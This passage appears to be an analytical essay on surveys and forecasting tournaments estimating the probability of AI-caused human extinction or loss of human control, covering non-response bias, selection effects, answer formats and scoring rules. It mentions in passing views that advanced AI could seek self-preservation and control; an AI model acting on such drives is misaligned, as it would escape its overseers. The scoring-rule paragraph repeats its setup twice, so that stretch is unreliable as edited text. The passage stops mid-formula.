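The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. To test whether payment would raise the response rate, they offered $50 to a random twentieth of the list and nothing to another twentieth. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. They estimated the survey took a median of 16 minutes.

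Software then gave each person a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey short. Someone might estimate when AI would manage four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. Almost everyone answered two questions about the worst outcomes, but the random selection led some critics to think that most people had skipped the questions about extinction.

One question asked respondents to assume that there will eventually be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

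The other question had three versions, and each person saw only one. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...", but they differed in the cause or the deadline. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact wording and results.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
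|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

### Reading the answers

A minority of very high answers pulled the means well above the medians. Even on the question with the lowest mean, one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25%.

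On the question that everyone received, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The second row of the table has a median twice as high as the first row's and a mean three points higher. But losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. No individual contradicted themselves, since nobody saw both versions of the question. However, random assignment should have produced two groups with similar opinions, and with this many answers the gap is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to believe in when the question specifies how it happens.

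The researchers were much less consistent about timing. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues accept that discrepancies like this are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

It is also not entirely clear which catastrophe respondents had in mind. The three versions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and Grace thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, partly because some respondents wrote in other disasters. Newspapers nevertheless reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

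The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, so researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more worried about its effects. Other surveys have produced lower figures. When Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors a similar question in 2019, the median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

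### Why some researchers declined

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take a survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He gave his reasons in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. He argued that almost any answers to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers.

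Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies only to the last row of the table. Respondents didn't have to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist to answer the other three questions, and the mean answers to those were higher. The comparison is imperfect because dividing 100% among five outcomes may lower the figure for each. But the assumption doesn't seem to be what makes the survey's results alarming. His point about careful analysis is harder to answer, because a researcher who makes dozens of predictions in a quarter of an hour can't analyze each one as carefully as Carlsmith analyzed his.

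Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected the people who do answer are more junior or keener to be heard. She also pointed out that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics distrusted the survey because some of its funding came from organisations linked to effective altruism.

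Refusals like Dietterich's could bias the result even if every question were fair. If researchers who find talk of extinction silly tend not to answer, those who do will be more worried than the field as a whole. The response rate was 15%, so the organisers have no direct evidence of what the other 85% think. On the question that everyone received, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Among all the people the team reached, the true share would be about 9% if every non-respondent would have given less than 5%, and about 94% if every non-respondent would have given 5% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence about why people didn't respond, which the survey answers alone can't provide.

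### Grace's evidence on non-response

In October 2025, Grace argued in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods, that concerned people probably hadn't inflated the answers much. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. If questions about extinction had driven sceptics away, many more people should have dropped out when they reached them. Grace calculated that the medians would still have been 5% even if the few who left or skipped questions had been the least worried people in the sample.

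Grace thinks most of the people who never started the survey couldn't have been avoiding questions about extinction, because the invitation didn't mention the subject. It did include the organisers' names and links to earlier rounds, so some recipients could have guessed. In 2022 she tried different combinations of logos on the email, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. All of them got response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She admits that this wasn't a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the email at the same time.

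Another 492 people, about 15% of everyone who opened the survey, left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so Grace expects that many left before reaching it. She considers the possible bias small, though it may not be negligible. If all 492 would have given less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall to just below 5%.

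The team also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, so Mitchell was right that senior people answer less. But the opinions of those who responded were much the same, with 59% giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. People with 20 or more years in their current field were somewhat less worried, at 48%.

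People in Asia were less likely to respond, which may instead have made the overall estimate slightly too low. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. These comparisons don't show whether worried researchers were more likely to respond than unworried ones of the same age, country and employer.

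Grace's best evidence on whether worry about AI led people to take the survey comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. The survey included a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", so committed AI safety researchers can't have been a large part of the sample. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who had barely considered the topic are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about it.

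This makes it hard to attribute the 5% to enthusiasts, but people who dislike the subject may still have stayed away. In the 2024 round, Grace gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part, and twelve did. Two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. One worried that it would help the case for slowing AI down, or that long-term risks would draw attention from present ones. Twelve replies out of tens of thousands of invitations are too few to estimate how common such objections are, and people who boycott a survey may not bother to explain why.

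Grace also defends the survey's 15% response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found that those with more than 20,000 invitations had an expected response rate of about 10%, and a more recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. By comparison, 15% is respectable, but a survey can have a normal response rate and still be biased.

A little arithmetic shows how much bias would matter. Suppose researchers who give at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome are *k* times as likely to respond as those who give less. Since 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, the share in the whole field would be

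$$\frac{0.58/k}{0.58/k + 0.42}$$

If *k* is 1.4, just under half the field would give at least 5%, so the true median would be below 5%. Response rates differed by about that much between highly cited researchers and the average person on the list, so a similar difference between worried and unworried researchers is plausible. If *k* is 2, about 41% of the field would still give at least 5%, and about 27% would give at least 10%.

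The exact median is therefore less certain than Grace's defence suggests, but the bias would have to be enormous for concern about extinction to be rare among AI researchers. Grace doesn't think the forecasts are very reliable, and she discusses separately whether people who write 5% really mean something far smaller. She mainly wants to use the survey to show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, which others have often denied.

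### Asking the people who work on the risk

Surveys of people who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field and in AI safety, surveyed the people due to attend. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in Grace's survey.

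The nearest equivalent in Grace's survey is the version with a 100-year deadline, but the summit's question didn't specify AI as the cause. One summit respondent said that most of their probability for extinction came from the effects of technological progress more generally, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. People also disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Two and a half years of rapid AI progress also separate the surveys. The most obvious difference, though, is who answered them.

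People join a field partly because they already think its subject matters. Imagine 1,000 young researchers, of whom 900 put the risk from AI at 2% and 100 put it at 30%. The average is 4.8%. Now suppose that 1% of the first group and 40% of the second go to work on AI safety. The new field has 49 members, nine from the first group and 40 from the second. A survey of these experts would find an average estimate of about 25%, about five times that of the original 1,000, even though nobody had learned anything or changed their mind.

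This is a selection effect, and it also works in the other direction. Someone who thinks that advanced AI will probably kill everyone may not want to help build it, so researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences could be less worried than a neutral group with the same technical knowledge. Selection doesn't mean that either group is wrong. People who chose AI safety because they thought the risk was 30% may have had good reasons, and they have had more time than most to check them. But they would give high numbers even if their work had taught them nothing, so those numbers are weak evidence of what a person learns by studying the risk.

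When a survey is taken at an invitation-only meeting, the choice of guests also affects who answers. One critic of the summit survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and had given them memos written by prominent members of the same circle. An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards that outlook, but thought that many had answered before reading the memos. The published results included a warning that the sample probably leaned towards people who already considered the risks serious.

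The same problem appears within Grace's survey. On the extinction questions, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a topic should improve a person's predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are worried.

Their paper contains a more dramatic version of this comparison, but it may be unreliable because two of the tables conflict. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot put the probability of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In the other, both groups have a median of 5% on the same question. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, so at least one of the tables must be wrong.

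### Two camps and a question of cause

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most direct attempt to answer the question in its title. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. He recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship that he also belonged to. His main results are levels of agreement with nine statements, not probabilities.

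Respondents fell into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. This camp also wanted AI that surpasses the best human scientists to arrive sooner. The other camp saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and wanted developers to be more cautious.

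The camps overlapped more than this description suggests. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements, if everyone rated both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

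Field also checked how well respondents knew AI safety terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence", the thesis about power-seeking that Thorstad disputes, well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew such terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

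The data are compatible with that, but they fit other explanations just as well. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety and learn its terms than people who find the subject foolish. People's jobs could also produce the pattern. About 23% of the sample, or roughly 25 people, were familiar with scalable oversight. The sample included about ten safety researchers, who were unusually worried and likely to know the term, so they alone could account for much of the difference.

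The correlations are also modest. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so either one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. An argument from this that concern about AI comes from not knowing how the technology works would be no better than the one about sceptics.

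To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change what people know and see whether their opinions change too. Field tried something like this by randomly assigning each person one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and then asking for their opinions again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is some evidence that exposure to the arguments doesn't quickly change people's minds. But only 87 people got past the reading, divided among four texts, and a passage that takes less than five minutes to read teaches people much less than they would learn from studying the literature.

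Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. This could distort the correlations as well as the averages. If sceptics who knew the safety literature well were especially likely to ignore his email, the link between scepticism and unfamiliarity with it would look stronger in the sample than it is.

### National security practitioners

Concern extends beyond people who build AI or study its dangers. Between April and July 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Only one in four gave a double-digit probability to an AI-caused global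 catastrophe by 2050. Many apparently think people could lose control of AI without a global catastrophe following.

Selection probably affected these results too. More than 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so their answers may not reflect the views of military officers and intelligence analysts in general. They also answered during a run of serious AI incidents and intense policy debate, whereas Grace's respondents answered in the autumn of 2023.

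## How wording and answer format change the answer

Even a perfectly representative survey's result would depend on how it asked for the probability. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about human extinction in two formats, their median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted a group of ordinary people to compare with the experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament on existential risk. It recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and asked them for percentages. Their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the tournament's figures for extinction from any cause as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Ezra Karger,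 the institute's research director, said in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that his first thought had been that they could have just asked random people on the internet.

The institute then surveyed the same group again, this time showing them ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to give each risk as a "1-in-X" chance. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

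The first of those medians is 750,000 times lower than the original 5%. Whatever these people believed about extinction, most of them can't have had a settled probability in mind.

### Floors, round numbers and anchors

Asking for a percentage probably inflates small estimates. People like whole numbers, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would have to write 0.0001%. If she writes 1% instead, to avoid saying that extinction is impossible, her answer is 10,000 times her actual estimate. Answers seem to cluster at 1%. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, although the median was around 15%.

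The floor can't be the whole explanation, because the median answers in the institute's survey were above it, at 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction of any kind. Karger thinks people often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000, since few things that happen on a normal day are as rare as the latter. They may use any smallish percentage to mean "unlikely". His example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. The hosts of a New York Times podcast asked her about the chance that AI would cause human extinction. As he remembers it, she said she had to be an optimist, and then put it at about 15%.

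The odds format may push answers too far down. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which is called anchoring, and the institute had just shown its respondents 1 in 10 million. In later work it removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability left. Karger isn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or only wanted to say that the risk was very low. If respondents only meant that the risk was very low, we can conclude little more from "1 in 15 million" than that they thought extinction was less likely than anything on the list, and a different list would have produced a different median.

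Examples can also make people more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of around one in 50,000. The lightning figure was useful because she suspected that fatal stings were more common than fatal lightning strikes, but it gives no similar clue about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

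The Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't separate the two effects. A commenter on its announcement suggested testing them separately with two groups. One would answer in percentages after seeing examples of rare events, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing examples of common ones, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die. If only the first group gave tiny probabilities, the examples would be responsible, and if only the second did, the format would be. New participants would also help, since some people may take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

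### Whether experts show the same effect

At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that an effect could be much smaller than a drop of six orders of magnitude and still be large. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' answers only a thousandfold, their median for extinction caused by AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

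Specialists can write very small percentages, as Thorstad did with his 0.00002%, but they also round. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* counts between five and eight superforecasters who answered exactly zero for each of four extinction risks in the tournament. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, so they presumably meant a very small probability. A few zeros barely affect the median, but rounding up to 1% would affect it much more if enough people did it.

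Wording also affects AI researchers' answers. The median doubled when Grace's question specified a loss of control. That is a small change next to a factor of 750,000, but the researchers gave percentages in response to both versions, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have answered in odds. Answer format is a less promising explanation for the gap between experts and superforecasters in the institute's tournament. Both groups gave percentages, so the format could explain the gap only if it inflated the experts' answers more.

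Researchers can look for a better format by asking about risks they can measure, such as the chance that a falling fridge will kill someone. In 2024 Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind. According to 80,000 Hours, some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but the team had forecasts from only a few hundred people and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. A format that works for measurable risks might still fail for extinction, which has no base rate. Karger suggests moving gradually to harder questions, such as how likely lightning will be to kill a random person 50 years from now.

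Until someone tests whether the answer format changes experts' estimates, a median of 5% from people answering in percentages is reasonable evidence that they don't dismiss the risk, but much weaker evidence that they would reject an estimate of one in a thousand. The difference matters for any calculation that multiplies the probability by the number of lives at stake.

### Predicting a vote instead of an event

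Readers can also mistake a respondent's sensible answer to one question for the answer to another, as happened with the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. One question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

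The LEAP survey asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress", not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared reading the answers as probabilities to misreading an election forecast. A prediction that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

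A simplified case with two outcomes shows the difference. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happens, and 10% to choose "rapid" even if progress is slow. The share she should expect to choose "rapid" is

$$0.20 \times 90\% + 0.80 \times 10\% = 26\%$$

So she believes that rapid progress has a 20% chance and correctly answers 26%. That is her best answer because the institute scores her by squared error, which rewards the average of the possible results. If it used absolute error, she should answer 10%, because she thinks that is the most likely share.

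Working backwards is harder. If *a* is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" when progress is rapid, *b* is the share that would choose it when progress is slow, and *s* is the expected share overall, then the forecaster's probability of rapid progress is

$$p = \frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

With *s* at 23%, the probability of rapid progress is 23% if the panel is always right (*a* = 100%, *b* = 0). It is 16% if 90% of panellists would be right whether or not rapid progress happens, and 5% if 80% would be. Someone who expects many panellists to miss rapid progress when it happens could have a probability above 23%. The published average is compatible with all of these beliefs.

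Probably few panellists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and a superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread it. Panellists who skimmed it might have given their own probability of rapid progress, which is how the announcement described their answers. The blogger titotal, who took up Bouchard's criticism, argued that nobody can now tell which question people thought they were answering.

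The institute asked forecasters to predict the panel's vote because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question might have no agreed answer to score. The vote will be a definite number, and the institute can reward forecasters for predicting it. Karger added that the method separates a panellist's own opinion from his view of the group, so someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of how his colleagues will vote.

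titotal accepted the need for questions that can be scored but doubted that one question could do both jobs. A forecaster who predicts a 50% vote for "rapid" may trust the panel and think the odds of rapid progress are even. He may also think that the panel will choose at random. titotal would first ask people for their own probability and then add a question about the panel, which the institute could score.

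By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other supporting evidence, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. The error does matter to anyone trying to estimate overall risk from LEAP's later forecasts of catastrophe, which the experts made separately for slow and rapid progress. Combining those forecasts requires the probability of each kind of progress, and a prediction of how panellists will vote is a poor substitute for that probability.

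Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could handle about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. She thought this very high starting point might lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. Connacher Murphy, who worked on the report, replied that anyone expecting less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The scenarios could still have anchored people's answers, and testing for this would require the institute to give another group a different set. Murphy said that LEAP would include tests of framing.

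### Asking people what worries them

Some surveys don't ask for a probability. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% of Americans in a 2023 survey agreed with the statement "AI is likely to cause human extinction". This is hard to reconcile with a median of 2%, unless many respondents took "likely" to mean something very weak or found it easier to agree than to object. The statement also had no deadline.

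Fewer people name AI as a likely cause of human extinction when they have to think of the causes themselves than when they choose from a list. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change. In a YouGov poll the year before, people chose up to three causes from a list, and 17% picked AI.

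| Question about AI and human extinction | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage chance by 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | College graduates | 2% (median) |
| "1-in-X" chance by 2100, with examples (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same group | 1 in 30 million (median) |
| Percentage chance by 2100 (Rethink Priorities) | Americans | About 15% (median) |
| Agree or disagree that AI is "likely" to cause it (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*) | Americans | 47.9% agreed |
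| Up to three causes from a list (YouGov) | Britons | 17% chose AI |
| Three causes, without a list (Rethink Priorities) | Britons | 9% named AI |

Respondents gave AI as a cause less often in Rethink Priorities' open survey than in YouGov's. This is surprising because nearly everyone in the open survey gave three causes, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average. The extra answers should have made every cause more common in the open survey, as they did for climate change. Rethink Priorities offers two possible explanations. People may find extinction by AI plausible only once someone suggests it, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly.

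For a University College London survey, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the team argues that surveys asking for probabilities of catastrophe hide the uncertainty and variety of researchers' opinions.

The 3% figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team coded 3,718 answers by hand after experimenting with automated methods. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of them, keeping AI aligned with human values or under control in 4.0%, and human disempowerment in 1.0%. Together, these three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, because one answer could fall into several categories. The most common worry,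 malicious use, came up in only 10.6%.

Karanam answers the question in the title with "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data allow. Suppose every researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and will almost certainly flood the internet with misinformation. Most could reasonably say misinformation worries them most, and 3% might name extinction. Now suppose 97% of researchers put extinction at one in a million and the other 3% are terrified of it. In both cases, 3% would name extinction in answer to the open question, but the median probability would be 5% in the first case and one in a million in the second.

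The UCL result therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the 5% median in Grace's survey. A person's greatest worry also depends on how soon the harm might come, how bad it would be, and whether it affects their own work. The Delphi study of AI risks found a similar mismatch within one group of experts. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to choose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, the risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24, but it ranked twentieth for severity. The experts could choose concerns from outside their own fields, which may explain some of the difference.

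The open-ended question is better evidence of what researchers worry about most, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry mostly about something else. If extinction were most researchers' main worry, far more than 3% should have named it, even allowing for a response rate of about 4%.

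## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

A survey respondent may spend only a minute or two on a question about extinction and loses nothing by getting it wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers through the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and other threats and tried to persuade one another.

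### How the XPT worked

To find experts, the institute contacted university departments, companies and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and analysts chose 80 based on their publications and work history. Of these, 32 specialised in AI, and most of the others worked on nuclear, biological or climate risks. The experts differed from the superforecasters in more than their knowledge of the subject. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

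The tournament had four stages. Forecasters first gave their probabilities privately, then discussed the questions in teams and revised their answers. In the third stage, the discussion widened beyond the original teams so that superforecasters and experts could challenge each other. In the fourth, everyone made a final forecast. Each team also wrote a rationale setting out its main arguments, and the institute awarded prizes for good ones. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that forecasters had an incentive to write rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

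The XPT defines an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It counts any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The median forecasts for AI experts come from about 30 people.

| Event caused by AI | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
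| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups disagreed less, in relative terms, about later deadlines. The AI experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, but eight times theirs by 2100. The 2030 comparison may not mean much, since the superforecasters' median was one in a million and people are bad at telling such small probabilities apart.

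Most of the disagreement was about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth of theirs. Ratios of medians are a crude measure, but these suggest that the two groups had fairly similar views on how likely a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would be to kill nearly everyone.

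The superforecasters did consider AI a danger. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. When the institute asked how people would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in the survey after the tournament, which asked them to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

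### Months of argument, little agreement

The two groups hardly converged. The Forecasting Research Institute considered this the most puzzling scientific result of the tournament, because the forecasters had reasons to persuade each other and had exchanged millions of words.

Some teams argued that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill the millions of people who live in remote places. Others replied that an AI might improve itself until it had methods nobody had thought of, and that it would need to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about whether people would hand control of critical systems to AI because it was efficient, or refuse because it was obviously risky.

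Some participants blamed the format. One said that by the time the superforecasters and experts met, the tournament had been going for months and participants no longer had to post in the discussions. Another found written comment threads a poor way to settle such complicated questions and kept wanting to set up calls. By the end, 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who joined may also have been unusual. Superforecasters already see long forecasting tournaments as something they do, but an expert who agrees to spend months on one may be more open than most colleagues to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

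But better discussion might not have helped much. The 22 people in the institute's later adversarial collaboration spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. Karger told 80,000 Hours that by the end the worried and sceptical groups largely understood each other's arguments but had changed their views very little. The institute also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the groups closer together. The answer to the best single question could be expected to narrow the initial gap of roughly 25 percentage points by about one point.

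Another possible explanation is that superforecasters expected powerful AI to arrive later. In a survey after the XPT, they gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can replace human labour completely or that transform the world to a similar degree. When asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, superforecasters gave a median 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 6%.

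Hadshar compares superforecasters' answers to the follow-up question, which assumed AGI, with their earlier median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI, and concludes that assuming AGI more than quadrupled their estimate. But the follow-up question didn't say that AI had to be the cause, and in the tournament superforecasters had already given 1% and experts 6% for extinction from any cause. If people read the follow-up question literally, assuming AGI may have made no difference to their answers. If they took it to mean extinction by AI, as Hadshar does, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed the same technology, so timelines can't explain the remaining gap.

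### Why nobody can pay out on extinction

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people after the answer is known. With extinction this would encourage forecasters to lie. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *f*, and the organisers penalise her by the squared gap between her report and the outcome. Her expected penalty is

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2$$

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is *q* and reports *f*. Under a quadratic scoring rule, where lower scores are better, her expected score is *q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*². This is smallest when *f* equals *q*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. But if extinction happens, nobody will be there to work out the score, so the first term disappears. The remaining term, (1 − *q*)*f*², is smallest when *f* is zero, so a forecaster who believes the risk is 20% would get her best expected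 score by reporting no risk.

Users of Metaculus, an open forecasting site that awards points for accuracy, have joked about this flaw. Hadshar reports that Metaculus users put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 at 1.9%. Readers can't tell from that number whether the missing penalty lowered it. Many users may answer honestly because they care more about the question than about the points.

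Real money doesn't solve the problem. Since nobody could collect on a ticket for extinction, its price should be near zero whatever traders believe. A market could instead sell a ticket that pays a dollar in *T* years if humanity survives. If traders care only about expected returns and can earn interest at a rate *r* elsewhere, the ticket is worth

$$\frac{1-q}{(1+r)^T}$$

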